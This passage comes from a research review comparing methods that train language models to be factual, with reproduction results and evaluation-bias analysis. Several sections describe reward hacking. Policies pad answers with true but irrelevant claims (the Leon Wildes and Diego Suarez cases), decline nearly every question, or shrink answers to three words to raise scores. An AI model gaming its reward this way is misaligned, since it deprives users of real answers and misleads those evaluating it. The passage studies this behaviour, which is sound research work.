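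The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of terms. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the base model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
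| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with precision and detail does best when measured by its facts and worst according to the judge. Without the relevance term, the policy padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a policy was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

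The relevance term reduces the benefit of padding, but padding can still raise the reward. With λ = 0, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 gets 15/21 = 0.71 for precision. Twenty more true claims, however irrelevant, raise this to 35/41 = 0.85. The gain of 0.14 is larger than the 0.1 that the answer can lose for relevance.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) makes relevance a condition by giving any answer below a relevance threshold −1, regardless of its facts. Otherwise, each true claim adds 1 − ε to the reward and each false one subtracts ε. A claim with probability p of being true therefore adds p − ε on average, so the policy benefits from including a claim only if p is greater than ε. Padding an answer with true claims would still raise the reward if the answer stayed above the relevance threshold.

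### What the main studies varied

None of the main studies keeps everything except the unit constant, and two of them do not vary the unit at all.

| Study | What it varied | What it left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (FoRAG) | Unit judged; unit scored | Loss formula, timing of rewards, training time |
| Wu, Hu and colleagues | Unit scored, number of criteria and kind of label, all together | The effect of each change alone |
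| Qiu and colleagues | Unit scored | Answer length |
| Yin and colleagues | Unit scored | Whether the reward scaling suited every unit |
| Lightman and colleagues | Unit judged: step or whole solution | Labelling cost |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Whole-answer or claim verdicts | Evidence shown to the judge, number of grades, answer length |
| Lin and colleagues | Source of answers; added factuality pairs | Unit judged (always claims) |
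| Huang and Chen | Sentence loss added or removed | Total weight on factuality, answer length |
| Gu and colleagues | Sentence mask on or off | Amount of text in the loss |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Terms in the reward | Unit judged (always claims) |

### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce five methods in their original settings: FLAME, FactAlign, FactGRPO, and two designed around short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It also rewards format and facts in the reasoning. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt and trains the policy with PPO.

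None of the five reproduced completely.

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
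| FAITH without its final search step, gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Some failures reflect how the method was rebuilt more than the method itself. Amatya and colleagues trained FactAlign without the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, although Huang and Chen had reported that leaving it out removed the gain and made answers repetitive. The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released did beat its base model by 2.7 points. The FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the original number of training steps, and its reward hardly rose. FLAME had no released code, and the rebuilt version used substitute reward models and a newer judge.

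The higher accuracy in KnowRL's row is misleading because the figure excludes questions that the model declines. Of 500 questions, the base model declined 10 per cent and answered nine of the other 449 correctly, an accuracy of 2.0 per cent. The released model declined 93 per cent and answered two of the other 35 correctly, an accuracy of 5.7 per cent.

KnowRL's reward encourages the policy to decline questions. If the policy has a probability p of being right, its average reward for attempting a question is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, while the reward for declining is 1. Declining therefore gives a higher average reward whenever p is below two thirds. In four of the five training runs, the policy ended up declining almost every question. In the fifth, which followed the paper's own recipe, the share of questions declined stayed at about 0.2 per cent.

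### All five on one model

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with every method. They used biographies, factual requests from AlpacaEval (Alpaca-Fact), and two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. They checked the long answers with VeriScore and graded the short ones with GPT-4o. "Relevant only" means a language model first removed claims that did not address the question.

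| Method | Biography precision | Biography precision, relevant only | Biography F1, relevant only | Alpaca-Fact precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 | 62.4% | 23.1% |
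| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 | 10.1% | 17.0% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model, though two gains were statistically significant. FAITH's precision on relevant claims rose only because its answers to biography requests were about three words long. FactGRPO's F1 on relevant claims rose by 1.7 points, but that gain is no longer significant if the target number of claims rises from 20 to 23, the median when the pool includes all the final models.

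The first stage of training, in which the policy imitates example answers, had more influence than the rewards. In FAITH, this stage shortened biographies from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began. In methods with this stage, later training changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant. Reinforcement learning and offline methods such as DPO did about equally well.

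### True claims that do not answer the question

VeriScore credits any supported claim, even an irrelevant one. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO policy replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens, consider the climate and soil, and aim for a certain look. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. This policy was trained without the relevance term in its reward, but the policy from a second run with the full reward behaved much the same.

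For each method that wrote at length, 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies contained such claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues describe this as exploitation of the reward, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. But most of the problem existed before training. The untrained model lost 6.8 points on biographies, compared with 4.1 for FactGRPO, and 12.7 points on Alpaca-Fact, compared with 15.3 for FactGRPO.

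### How much the measurement matters

Changing the evidence had a larger effect than changing the method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

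The results also depended on the judge, and up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA changed when another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked the short answers. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6 to 46.6 per cent, although FactGRPO and FAITH remained far behind. Even two runs of the same scoring tool extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

To check the automatic verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's results. They agreed on 78 per cent of the claims they both judged for web support. VeriScore gave the same verdict as the researchers on 84 per cent of the claims on which they agreed. It was right on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected.

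VeriScore's precision figures are therefore probably too low. If it accepts 35 per cent of a policy's claims, these error rates imply that the evidence supports about 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 57 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on the claims the annotators found easiest to agree on. A policy trained with VeriScore as its reward would also lose credit for many well-supported statements.

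The relevance filter has a similar bias. It was right on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so irrelevant claims are probably less common than the drops in precision suggest.

### Limits of the common test

In the common test, Amatya and colleagues used one base model and trained it only once with each method. They trained small adapters, which are sets of added weights, instead of the whole model, and used less training than in the original papers. Larger models or longer training might have produced gains, particularly for FactGRPO.

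FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the common test. Its central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but the first stage in this test used answers from people and from Llama 2 70B, a different model. Results from Lin and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues suggest that training on such answers can do considerable harm.

The study also did not isolate granularity. FLAME ranks whole answers, FactAlign adds sentence labels and FactGRPO counts claims, but these methods differ in their algorithms, training data and first stages too. All three ended up close to the untrained model on long answers, so we cannot tell from these results which level of feedback works best. The results give good reason to doubt the size of the published gains, but they do not show that finer labels are useless.
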